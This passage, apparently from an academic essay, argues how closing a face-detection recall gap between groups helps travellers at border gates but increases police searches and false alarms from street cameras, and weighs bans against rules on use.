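Cook and colleagues start from the opposite position, that automated face recognition should work for everyone, whatever group they belong to. They have in mind systems that control access and process travellers, where a person the camera misses has to wait for a manual check. Arguing that these systems should not exist does not help someone who needs to cross a border next week.

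The two positions conflict less than they seem, because they concern different uses. Suppose a border gate and a street camera use the same detector, which finds 95% of faces in group A and 80% in group B, and 100,000 people from each group pass both. The street camera compares every face it finds with a police watch list. Among people not on the list, it wrongly flags 0.1% of the found faces in group A and 0.2% in group B. A difference of that size is realistic, since Geradts found that one commercial system falsely matched Afro-Caribbean faces in simulated security video at twice the average rate.

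| | Group A | Group B | Group B if the detector found 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a staffed desk at the gate | 5,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Faces compared with the watch list on the street | 95,000 | 80,000 | 95,000 |
| People wrongly flagged on the street | 95 | 160 | 190 |

Closing the recall gap would spare 15,000 people in group B a delay at the gate. On the street, it would put 15,000 more of them through a police search and cause 30 more false alarms, even though the recognition stage is no worse. A regulator who looked only at recall would count both changes as the same improvement.

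However, being missed is weak protection. The kiosk model predicts that the cascade misses 24.34% of faces with the darkest skin. Even at that rate, a person who passes three cameras has only a 1.4% chance of being missed by all of them if the misses are independent. The chance is higher if the cameras tend to miss the same faces, but nobody can know in advance whether theirs will be one of them. Protection that depends on detectors' faults is also likely to disappear as detectors improve. Hassein himself describes the advantages as temporary and partial.

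A missed face does not always protect privacy. Ahan and colleagues propose a system that detects faces to anonymise them. If it misses someone, that person's face stays visible in the published picture while the others are anonymised. Similarly, when cameras are used to search for a missing child, a missed face can mean the child is not found.

A ban on street surveillance would protect everyone, including people whose faces are easy to detect. But campaigners who argue for a ban because the software is unreliable for Black people lose part of their case when developers fix the software. Hassein's stronger argument, that police would misuse even an accurate system, doesn't depend on errors.

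The remaining disagreement is about whether rules on use can work. Developers can't confine a better detector to the uses that people welcome, because a company that improves one for border gates can also sell it for street cameras. People who trust the law to restrict police cameras can support both equal detection and strict limits on surveillance. But anyone who shares Hassein's distrust of the state has a reason to refuse to help improve the detector at all, even though some people will then still be delayed at border gates.
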